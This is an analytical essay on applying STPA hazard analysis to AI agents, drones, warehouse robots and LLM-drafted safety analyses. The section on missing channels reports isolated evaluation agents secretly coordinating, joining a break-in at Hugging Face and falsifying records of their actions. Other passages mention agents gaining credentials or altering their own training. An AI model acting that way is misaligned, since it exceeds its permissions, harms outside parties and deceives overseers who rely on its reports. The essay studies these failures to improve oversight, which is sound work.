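A language model drafted the loss scenarios, and a second instance of the same model sorted them into types. The model also suggested candidate patterns for FRAM. The researchers checked the drafts, but checking is better at catching wrong scenarios than finding missing ones. They describe the results as candidates that may be incomplete. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* points out that people who use language models for hazard analysis rarely analyse the drafting tool. Here the tool is the same kind of system as the one under study,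 so it may overlook weaknesses that the two share.

Carlucci and colleagues say that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is true, but such tests don't examine review procedures or management, so finding more than they would shows little. Like most of Google's analyses, the study did not include a comparison with engineers who worked without the method. The researchers also recommend using STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each analysis can build on the one before. They ran the three in parallel, so this order is untested.

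A company could test some of the patterns directly. To find out whether an agent's explanations influence reviewers, it could plant known faults in code that never reaches production, hide the explanation from half the reviewers, and compare how many faults each group finds.

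## Where the division into controllers and controlled processes fails

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can analyse very complex systems and covers both intended and unintended behaviour. An analyst who draws a control structure assumes that they can list the control actions, that they know all the channels, that they can find out how each controller decides, that the structure stays the same during the analysis, and that its boundary is in the right place. These five assumptions nearly hold for an aircraft's brakes, but AI agents can violate all of them.

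### Control actions without a finite list

A pilot controls the aircraft through a limited number of levers, switches and buttons, so the list of control actions is finite. The same is true of the refund agent, which has one tool, and the calendar agent, which has three. The diagram for an agent with a command line may show only two control actions, writing code and running shell commands, but together they cover almost anything a computer can do. The analyst can still apply the four types of unsafe control action, but "the agent runs a shell command that causes a hazard" is too general for a designer to know what to prevent.

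Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, had the same difficulty with a simulated delivery drone. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) flies the drone. It turns sensor readings directly into movements, so there are no separate commands to list, and examining every combination of situation and movement would take too much computing. The researchers instead divided the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and treated each phase as something the drone does or fails to do. The four types then apply. For example, the drone might not avoid a tree in its path, or might swerve when nothing is there.

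An analyst can list a software agent's possible effects instead of its commands. A coding agent might delete production data, send data outside the company, use a credential or change a monitoring rule. For each effect, the analyst looks for a point that every action producing it must pass through, such as the code that carries out all deletions of storage volumes at Railway. A limit at that point applies even to commands that nobody has thought of.

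Some effects have no such point. If an agent writes a subtly faulty function, nothing about that action distinguishes it from thousands of harmless ones, and the harm may come weeks later, when another program runs the function.

Developers can also restrict an agent to one task, as Doshi and colleagues recommend. They add that some high-stakes settings may call for very little autonomy, or for no agent at all. Restriction makes a refund agent almost no less useful. But a coding agent without a command line can't run the code it writes, so a software company would lose much of what it wanted from the agent.

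### Channels that nobody drew

If a control diagram has no arrow between two controllers, the analyst will treat them as independent. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face.

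A diagram of the evaluation as planned would have shown thousands of separate control loops with one agent in each. In practice, many of the agents formed their own hierarchy. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. METR picked 30 agents' runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. It had become a controller, although nobody at OpenAI had given it that role. Since a language model reads commands and data as one text, any message channel between agents can also carry orders.

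The group achieved things no agent could have managed alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore have underestimated what they could do together. The feedback to people also became less reliable, because agents had falsified part of the record of what they did in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

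METR's figures are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked some of the communication. But the main finding, that many agents OpenAI believed to be separate were working together, doesn't depend on the exact counts.

An analyst can guard against this by assuming that agents running on the same infrastructure can communicate unless someone has shown that they can't. Drawing every possible link is impractical, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs. The analyst can instead draw the agents as a single controller and consider what they could do together with all their tools.

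*Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, an opinion piece in Homeland Security Newswire, proposes testing agents as a group. In a "stand-down drill", an organisation orders a team of agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. Agents would have to pass the drill before getting access to the organisation's systems. The drill tests whether the organisation can shut down a team, but neither it nor any other test can establish that the organisation knows about every channel.

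### Controllers that nobody can read

To explain an unsafe control action, an analyst needs to know how the controller represented the controlled process and how it selected the action. Google's engineers could find this in the code of the quota rightsizer. In a trained model, the equivalent information is spread across a neural network that researchers can interpret only in part.

Barrett and colleagues point out that people's reasoning is also hard to observe, and that engineers have always included people in STPA. This reply is fair up to a point, but analysts have much less experience with AI models than with people. They know from long experience how people go wrong when tired, rushed or badly informed. They can also interview a pilot after an incident, whereas a model's explanation of its own action may be invented.

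In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to examine the inside of the model. They added data collection and model training to the control loops and described the model's functions layer by layer. Their case study was an automatic emergency brake for a car. Later work has mostly left the model's internals unexamined and looked for other ways to find or contain its mistakes.

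#### Testing instead of inspection

Senczyszyn and colleagues ran their drone past a simulated tree in different winds. These are the shares of runs in which it succeeded:

| Wind speed | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the drone is safe to use in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if conditions otherwise resemble those in its training. At that wind speed, the drone failed in 5% of runs. Even in still air, it came closer to the tree than the 0.25 metres its designers allowed, which the researchers list as a hazard in their analysis. The still-air result also comes from only 20 runs. A drone with a 5% chance of failing on each flight would still have a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row (0.95 to the power of 20).

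The researchers acknowledge that testing can miss rare cases. Testing shows which conditions go with failure but not why the network fails in them, so a designer can't be sure that a fix will work in untested conditions.

#### Analysing the people around the model

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three systems with different kinds of model:

| System | Model | Who makes the final decision | An unsafe control action |
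|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of sepsis in premature babies | Linear regression | A doctor | The data team chooses the wrong clinical measurements |
| Insulin doses for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | The algorithm | The pump releases too little insulin |
| Pictures for a video storyboard | Text-to-image generator | An artist | Developers set a safety filter at a level that lets harmful images through |

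The people who built these systems said they had little insight into or control over what their models had learned. They did control the data, the design and the way others used the results. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew their system boundaries around the processes of developing and using each model, with three diagrams per system. They also widened the range of losses to include privacy, creativity and diversity, and turned these changes into a guideline called PHASE.

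This approach finds problems that a test of the model would miss. The sepsis model could pass an accuracy check and still contribute to a death because a doctor misread its alarm. But the approach doesn't examine how a model computes its output. An analyst can explain how a team came to train the insulin algorithm on poor data, but not why the algorithm calculated a particular dose. This limit hardly matters for the sepsis model, because it is a linear regression and anyone can read its weights. None of the three systems was an agent.

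#### A supervisor that watches the model

Designers can also accept that a controller is unreadable and put a second one above it. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at MIT in March, describes a design of this kind that Amazon Robotics is developing for warehouse robots. The robots carry goods at up to 2 metres per second in spaces they share with workers, and an AI model identifies people and objects from laser and camera data.

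Negri began with a robot whose only safety check either lets it run or stops it. The analysis found nine unsafe control actions, such as a stop command that comes too late. In many of the scenarios, nothing breaks. In one, the warehouse's lighting changes slowly over three months, and the model's accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% without triggering an alarm. In another, 50 robots work in a system designed for 20, and the delay before a robot reacts rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. At full speed, this increases the distance a robot travels before reacting from 4 to 36 centimetres.

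The proposed supervisor sits between the human operator and the robot's navigation system and has three parts. A monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and growing delays. A predictor estimates what is about to happen. A decision engine can then change the robot's mode, slow it down or stop it. The supervisor works from measurements such as speed, delay and sensor signal quality, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the AI model.

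The design still has gaps. When inputs look unfamiliar, the supervisor must slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds. A robot at full speed could travel almost 4 metres in that time, while its ability to recognise people is in doubt. The target of detecting 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios would allow 1,000 misses. Negri's slides list all eight safety requirements as met, based only on the design. In March 2026 the simulations were still under way, and Amazon had not scheduled a planned pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120.

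A supervisor is also one more thing that can go wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that added controls can make a complex system riskier because they make it more complex. Leveson answers that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Amazon's supervisor comes from such an analysis, and its designers still expect some interventions to create new hazards. Their target is at most 2%.

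The approach suits software agents less well than robots. A supervisor can interpret a robot's distance from a person without knowing what the robot is trying to do. It can likewise count an agent's refunds or deletions, but many harmful actions by a coding agent look like ordinary work unless someone knows what the code is for.

### A structure that changes

An analysis takes weeks, and the control structure may change before the analysis is finished or soon afterwards. Sometimes people change the structure without changing the software. Rismani and colleagues note that the sepsis alarm only advises doctors until a hospital requires them to follow it. The alarm then effectively becomes a controller, and a diagram that shows the doctor in control is out of date.

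Agents can also change the control structure. Suppose the refund agent in the earlier example could create helpers when the shop is busy. If the shop caps each agent's refunds at $500 a day, the agent and ten helpers can together refund $5,500 without any of them exceeding its limit. The PocketOS agent gained a permission by finding a token. An agent that works on AI development might alter the data or code used to train its successor, or itself. Barrett and colleagues leave for later work both AI that modifies its own training and systems with no single controller.

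Aerospace engineers have dealt with part of this problem in teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, whose members come and go and pass authority to one another. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, say that STAMP did not fully define such interactions and that STPA needed more guidance for handling them. They describe nine interactions, including changes in who has authority, who is above whom, who belongs to the team, and who can communicate.

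An analyst then has to look for unsafe combinations of control actions as well as unsafe single actions. If two refund agents share a queue, both may refund the same order, or each may leave it to the other. With n controllers that can each give or withhold m commands, there are 2^(n×m) combinations. Two controllers with two commands each have 16, and five agents with ten tools each have more than a thousand trillion. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a 2024 MIT doctoral thesis, Kopeikin developed an algorithm that keeps the number manageable by working with more abstract combinations. Applying the extended method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft revealed causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

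*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applied a related extension to multi-drone missions run by Norway's defence research establishment. Observers there had seen unclear roles and conflicting intentions among operators and autonomous drones.

These methods work when designers know in advance what kinds of change can happen. For AI agents, the analyst can treat each kind of change as a control action and check "the agent creates another agent" or "the agent obtains a credential" against the four types of unsafe control action, like any other command. Designers can also place limits where changes among the agents can't affect them. If the payment service caps the day's total for the whole shop, the cap holds regardless of the number of helpers.

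Changes to training are harder to handle. Senczyszyn and colleagues retrain their drone to fix the problems they find, then analyse it again because results for the old network may not hold for the new one. This works if people decide when a new version goes into use. If an agent can change its own training without approval, nobody can say which version the analysis applies to. Rismani and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in all three of their cases, where updates or wider use could outpace the safeguards.

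### A boundary in the wrong place

Everything outside the boundary of an analysis belongs to the environment, which the designers don't try to control. An analyst who drew the boundary around OpenAI's test systems would have left out Hugging Face, the victim of the attack. An otherwise correct analysis can miss a loss because the party that suffers it is outside the boundary.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an older example. (AUC, "area under the curve", is a common measure of a model's accuracy.) Until the 1960s, the American car industry summed up road safety as engineering, education and enforcement. "Engineering" meant the design of roads, while education and enforcement were meant to improve drivers. This definition of safety left out everything that carmakers controlled. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) moved the boundary to include the car and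 what happens to the people inside it in a crash.

Kroll and colleagues recommend STAMP for AI, but they warn that an "analysis is only valid inside the frame it draws" and that it uses stand-ins for the things that matter. The more detailed the analysis is, the more likely people are to believe that a system that passes it is safe. They add that the boundary between a system and its environment is often hard to define firmly. They leave open whether STAMP will work for AI systems, which learn from examples instead of following a specification, and whether the language of safety engineering can fully describe social and ethical harms.

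An AI company under pressure to release a product could redraw the boundary of an STPA until the worst hazards fall outside it. Silicon Valley Bank treated a stress test in a similar way. The test showed that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates, and the risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off a run, and it collapsed.

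Drawing more than one boundary helps. When Rismani and colleagues analysed the image generator, they found "use of the demo" too vague to determine whether a hazard was controllable. They drew a boundary around making and publishing one storyboard, where the artist's prompts, the filters and the decision to publish all offered some control. But that analysis does not cover people who use the same generator for other purposes, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for analysts to have time to diagram each one.

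Kroll and colleagues also suggest appointing critics to challenge safety claims. A critic could ask who outside the boundary could still be harmed. They caution that, in experiments, appointed devil's advocates had limited effect when colleagues regarded the role as a formality. Critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision.

### When no working control structure is possible

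Writing about superintelligent systems, Barrett and colleagues reply that a failed attempt to draw a control structure is itself a finding and a reason not to build the system. This reply applies to all five objections. Rismani and colleagues expect that showing where control is missing will help identify agents that are inherently unsafe or uncontrollable.

There is a precedent in aerospace for waiting when no adequate analysis exists. According to Kopeikin's thesis, few systems with team-like control had entered service in safety-critical fields because existing methods could not show that they were safe. Engineers worked on the method while they waited.

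The reply works only when the failure is visible to the analyst, and two of the five kinds of failure usually aren't:

| What goes wrong | Would the analyst notice? | Can it be repaired? |
|---|---|---|
| No finite list of control actions | Yes. One entry stands for countless commands | Mostly, by listing effects or restricting the agent to a task |
| Missing channels | Usually not | Partly. The analyst can assume that agents communicate, but can't prove that the diagram is complete |
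| A controller nobody can read | Yes. The analyst can't fill in its beliefs or decision rule | No. Tests and supervisors can only limit the harm |
| A changing structure | Yes, if the agent's tools allow the change | Yes, if people must approve each change. No, if the agent can alter its own training without approval |
| A misplaced boundary | Usually not | Partly, with several boundaries and independent critics |

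A diagram based on the plan for OpenAI's evaluation would have been tidy, with each agent in its own loop. An analyst can nearly always draw some diagram, and an arrow marked "stop" looks the same whether or not the agents will obey it. Failing to draw a diagram is therefore much stronger evidence that a system is unsafe than completing one is evidence that the system is safe.

The division can also fail because of a limitation in the method, not a flaw in the system. Rismani and colleagues note that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out much of how people work together, such as joint decisions and social influence. Many useful human institutions fit a control diagram poorly. Before rejecting a system, designers should check whether the missing control matters for a specific hazard.

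Someone also has to act on the finding. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers repeatedly warned that its rockets were not designed for such cold weather, and NASA launched anyway. An AI company that has already promised customers a product will be under similar pressure to release it. Many agents are already in use, so it is too late to decide not to build them.

Where the division fails, designers can remove the parts they can't control. If nobody can say what an agent might do with a command line, designers can replace the command line with a short list of tools. They can also stop an agent from creating other agents if nobody can keep track of the ones it creates. Designers can then redraw the diagram and check whether the remaining system has a controller for each hazard.

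## How complete and repeatable the analyses are

Checking that each hazard has a controller is useful only if the analysts have found nearly all the hazards. Nobody can count what an analysis missed, so researchers compare STPA's findings with those of other methods, or with incidents the analysts didn't know about. At least one independent comparison contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA has always found everything the older methods found.

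### Comparisons with older methods

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) tested 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, most of whom had little experience of safety analysis. Three groups of seven analysed a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, and listed software safety requirements for each. Each group used a different method on each system, with two hours of training and two hours of work per method.

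| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column adds up to 100% because the researchers measured each method's output against the combined output of all three, not against a list of what each system needed. A group could therefore score well just by writing more. The second column is better evidence, since listing more requirements of the same type doesn't raise the score. By that measure STPA was far ahead of fault trees but only a little ahead of FMEA, and it took longer than both.

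In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA to a car's forward collision avoidance system and compared the results with their earlier STPA of the same system. FMEA found 21 hazards, including eight that STPA missed. STPA found 22, including 11 that FMEA missed. (A diagram in the paper gives nine instead of 11, because two of the STPA hazards each match two of the FMEA ones.) The researchers concluded that the methods gave similar results, although STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors.

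A defender of STPA could object that this analysis was poor, because many of its "hazards", such as the failure of the object detection system, would count as causes under Leveson and Thomas's rules. Different analysts might also have got different results with either method.

More favourable comparisons tend to come from people who helped develop STPA. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015) argue in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes* that the standard safety assessment for civil aircraft is of limited use for complex modern aircraft. The aviation industry has so far added STPA to that process without replacing it. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, presents an industry document that describes STPA as a "supplemental lens". The results for the collision avoidance system support using both methods,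 since an engineer who used only one would have missed at least eight hazards.

### A test against real incidents

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 experts from the FAA, other aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and applied it to aircraft systems that regulators had already approved. A separate team collected incidents involving the same systems, and the analysts saw these incidents only after finishing their analyses.

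In vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, the main example is software that shuts down an engine stuck at high thrust when the pilots are trying to stop on the runway. One unsafe control action is giving the shutdown command in flight. The analysts found three flaws that could make the software shut down both engines:

- two failures that combine in an unexpected way;
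- a single failure that affects several software systems;
- an interaction between three systems, with no failure at all, when a pilot moves the thrust levers faster than usual in certain conditions.

The software had shut down both engines on aircraft in 2016 and 2018. After the second incident, the crew couldn't restart the engines, so the aircraft was stuck on the runway. Mechanics found no failed part. vanHoudt and Thomas say the flaws behind both incidents exactly matched the analysts' findings.

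This is stronger evidence than Google's judgement that STPA would have prevented past outages, because the analysts reached their findings before they saw the incidents. It would be weaker if whoever chose the systems or led the sessions already knew about the incidents. The project compared STPA only with the original certification work. A new team that spent the same time on the system using another method might also have found the two flaws that involve failures, since fault trees are designed to find those.

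The project's other findings come from surveys of the participants. For example, 69% thought STPA would catch the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, 6% disagreed and 25% did not answer. But the participants already knew what an analysis would have needed to find, because faulty assumptions about the aircraft's software and pilots had contributed to two famous crashes.

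### Would two teams find the same things?

Neither comparison with FMEA had two teams apply STPA to the same system. In the Stuttgart study, only one group used each method on each system, so differences between the groups could explain part of any difference between the methods. The drone wargame comes closest to testing whether teams agree. The two teams' hazards largely matched, but the defenders missed one hazard and about half of the attacks.

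STPA makes some agreement between analysts likely because they all check every control action for the same four types of unsafe control action. But analysts choose the losses, the system boundary, the level of detail and the contexts, so their results can still differ. One analyst of the refund agent might write that it must not pay "when the shop owes nothing on the order". Another might write three entries, for items never returned, returned too late or already refunded, which together cover no more than the first analyst's single entry.

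Differences in wording also make agreement hard to measure. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* compared analyses written by different language models, first by the words they shared and then by their meaning. Comparing meanings raised the measured agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points.

If two teams work independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how much both of them missed. Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

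estimated total = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

Suppose each team finds 20 unsafe control actions. If both teams found the same 16, the estimated total is 25. They have found 24 between them, so they have probably missed about one. If they have only 10 in common, the estimated total is 40. They have found 30, so they have probably missed about 10. The formula assumes that all the items are equally easy to find and that the teams don't share blind spots. Two teams with the same training probably do share some, so the true number missed is likely to be higher.

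### An audit of one failed project

In March 2025 the engineering standards organisation SAE published J3307, which sets out what a team must do to claim that it has carried out STPA. Customers can refer to it in contracts. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes how auditors used J3307 on a US government project. A talented team had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without producing the results its sponsor expected.

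The auditors reviewed the team's losses, hazards, control structures, unsafe control actions, scenarios and constraints, and checked whether each result could be traced to the ones before it. They also interviewed the team, the office that managed the project and neighbouring teams. They then scored the project on 70 items from the standard, from 0 for "not addressed" to 3 for "fully addressed":

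| Score | Items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team used STPA's vocabulary but had skipped most of the required activities, and some of the work it had completed lacked the evidence the standard requires. According to Thomas and Young, the main causes were that the team had no experienced person to guide it, its members had no formal training in STPA, and nobody had planned how to review the work. By contrast, they say, a US Air Force team with training and guidance finished an analysis in one to two weeks, before a test flight of an aircraft flown by AI.

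To judge an analysis, a manager needs to do more than confirm that it contains a list of hazards and a table of unsafe control actions. A quick check is to pick a few constraints and ask the team to trace each one back to a loss. An AI company that publishes an "STPA" of its agents should be able to pass the same check.

The low scores don't establish why the project failed. J3307 did not exist when the team did much of its work, and the auditors scored only this project. If successful projects also skip many of the 70 items, the missing items may not matter much. Thomas and Young also have an interest in the answer, since Thomas helped develop STPA, Young created STPA-Sec, and they recommend training, certification and expert guidance. They say the audit gave the sponsor an explanation other than "STPA doesn't work". Poor execution may well explain this failure, but if supporters blame every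 failure on it, no result can count against the method. A fairer test would score many projects before anyone knew how they turned out.

A high score wouldn't prove that an analysis was complete either. An auditor can confirm that a team considered all four types of unsafe control action for each command, but not that the team thought of every context.

### Why STPA gives no probabilities

STPA has no step for calculating probabilities or ranking failures, so it ends with a list of scenarios and constraints in no particular order. With a fault tree, if an accident requires two independent parts to fail on the same flight, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the accident's probability is one in a million. FMEA gives a rougher ranking. Sulaman and colleagues scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and detectability, then multiplied the scores to get a priority of up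 to 125.

STPA's defenders think this is right for software. Engineers know how often a valve fails because they have watched many identical valves wear out. A software design flaw is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the conditions for it occur. To calculate the probability of the third engine flaw, an engineer would need to know how often pilots move the levers that quickly in those conditions. But an engineer who can ask that question has already found the flaw and can fix it.

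New technology also has no operating record from which to calculate a failure rate. Thomas and Van Houdt's participants saw STPA as a way to evaluate such technology before anyone uses it.

Scores can also hide mistakes. Sulaman and colleagues describe a detectability scale that gives a 5 to a cause that existing checks would almost certainly catch and a 1 to a cause they would probably miss. Multiplying by that score gives the easily detected cause the higher priority, the reverse of what an engineer would want.

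STPA doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't show which errors are most worth preventing. Suppose the refund shop can afford to prevent only one of two errors. The first costs $50 and happens every week, which comes to $2,600 a year. The second costs $5,000 but happens about once in ten years, or $500 a year on average. STPA would identify both errors but give the shop no reason to start with the first. It also doesn't show whether the remaining risk is below a regulator's legal limit or how much an insurer should charge.

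The case against probabilities is weaker for an AI agent's small, frequent errors, because developers can count them. If the shop checks 3,000 typical refunds and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 (3 divided by 3,000), provided that future cases resemble past ones. An attacker would deliberately create cases that don't. A sensible developer would therefore use STPA to find the scenarios, measure how often the common ones occur, and avoid assigning probabilities to attacks or to events that have never happened.

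### Analyses written by language models

Much of STPA is repetitive, which makes it a natural job for a language model. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, tried ChatGPT on an automatic emergency brake and on software that manages electricity demand. They compared its unsafe control actions with lists that human experts had already published:

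| How they used ChatGPT | Result |
|---|---|
| One request for the whole analysis | Found some new items but missed some of the experts' |
| A separate instruction for each step | Found all of the experts' items and more |
| Experts reviewed each answer and asked further questions | Found the most |

In the third arrangement, the experts deserve some of the credit. Two independent teams of experts checked the results, because whether an unsafe control action is correct is partly a matter of opinion.

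The researchers also tested different wordings of the request on 38 control actions. Spelling out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain request. However, the output was less complete than that from a general request telling ChatGPT to act as a safety expert, with an average of 1.5 fewer correct answers per control action.

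ChatGPT has changed a great deal since then, but *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) still found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Google's Gemini carried out STPA and FRAM without help.

#### A high score that is hard to interpret

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) built free software that stores each part of an analysis and its links to the other parts. They gave GPT-4o losses, hazards and the *STPA Handbook*'s control diagram of the airliner brakes, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) to be correct and useful.

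The second figure is misleading because the researchers' request included hazards from other systems that the handbook uses as examples. As a result, 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards, such as a satellite that can't collect data, and the judges marked all 22 as correct and useful. That leaves only 27 useful scenarios for the aircraft's own hazards, and even some of those had little to do with brakes. In one, a structural failure of the wing damages the airframe. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to avoid bare component failures of this kind.

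The researchers did not measure what GPT-4o left out. It may also have seen the handbook in training.

The model did better at tracing hazards to losses. Given 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook, it identified every link listed there. It also suggested some links that the handbook does not include. At least one of these looks like a real omission, the link between a bystander's unnecessary exposure to radiation and physical injury to a patient or bystander. An engineer can check a suggested link quickly, so this use of a model carries little risk.

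#### Turning STPA on the tool

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, treats the analysis software as a system that could cause harm, for example by citing a safety standard that does not exist. It applies STPA to such tools and derives 29 principles, including keeping a record of every request to a model. It then has models analyse the tool and searches the results for keywords that match the principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 26 of the 29, while GPT-4o and its smaller version covered 15.

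The same study had five models analyse an emergency brake, a medical pump and a drone's landing system, with identical instructions. On average, GPT-4o listed 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals, but switching models could make the list four times as long.

Longer lists are not necessarily more complete. When the researchers described the tool in 490 words instead of 66, the models wrote more and matched all eight of the principles about record-keeping and security, up from four. Some of that increase came from having more text to search. Giving the model more principles to follow had earlier seemed to improve coverage, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under stricter conditions. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so the study doesn't show how many of the 183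 entries were useful.

The study does support one gain in coverage. Because the software creates the slots that the model fills, the model can't silently skip a command or a type. It can still fill a slot badly, omit a context, or start from a diagram that is missing a controller.

#### Coverage or volume?

So far, automation has clearly increased the volume of output, but there is limited evidence that it improves coverage. The best evidence comes from only two systems and one step of the method, where ChatGPT found items missing from the experts' published lists. The difference between the Claude and GPT-4o results suggests that more capable models may find more.

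Someone has to check the output, and more output takes longer to check. If each of 183 unsafe control actions leads to four scenarios, an engineer has 732 scenarios to read, which takes about 24 hours at two minutes each.

*Integrating STPA with Large Language Models* (2026) warns of an "illusion of completeness" from long, fluent lists. It works through the example of a household smoke alarm but doesn't test a model or score any output. In one scenario, repeated false alarms lead a resident to disconnect the alarm, so it gives no warning of a real fire. A model might well suggest this scenario, but an engineer still has to check that it is possible with that particular alarm.

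The essay recommends comparing models with experienced analysts on how many known hazards they find, how many false ones they add, and how long experts need to check the results. Researchers could combine this with the FAA's approach by giving models and human teams a system whose incidents they have not seen. The incidents would have to be more recent than the models' training data, or a model might remember them.
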